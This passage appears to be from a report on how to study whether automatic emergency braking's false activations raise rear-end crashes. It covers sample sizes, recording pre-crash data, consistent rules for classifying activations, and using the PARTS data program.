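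The 1.3 million cars in each group would be enough to detect a 5% rise reliably, but detecting a 2.4% rise would take about 6 million per group. A study could easily find the benefit of a lower threshold and miss an equally large harm.

The solution is to record what AEB was doing just before each crash. Over 26 billion km, a group of cars would be hit from behind about 6,300 times, and a 2.4% rise would add 150 crashes. Random variation in the total could easily mask an increase that small. But if the cars stored the last few seconds of sensor and braking data, an investigator could directly count most of the crashes that followed a false activation, and separate them from those in which the car stopped for a good reason and surprised the driver behind.

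The researchers should use the same rule for every maker when deciding which activations were false, and they should set that rule before they see any scores. The replay method of Betschinske and Peters would be a reasonable start, with human reviewers checking a sample. The researchers should also record how badly people were hurt.

The study could account for differences between drivers by comparing the same cars before and after a software update that changes their score, as suggested earlier for Hyundai's recall. The evidence would be stronger if the maker released the update to cars in random order over a few months.

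PARTS already has most of the data for such a study, including crash reports, mileage and test results. It also wants to use data from connected cars to learn when safety systems are active and how closely people follow the vehicle ahead. It would have to add data on false activations and software versions, which carmakers may not want to share. But PARTS could group the results by score, as it did with NHTSA's older tests, and publish them without naming models.
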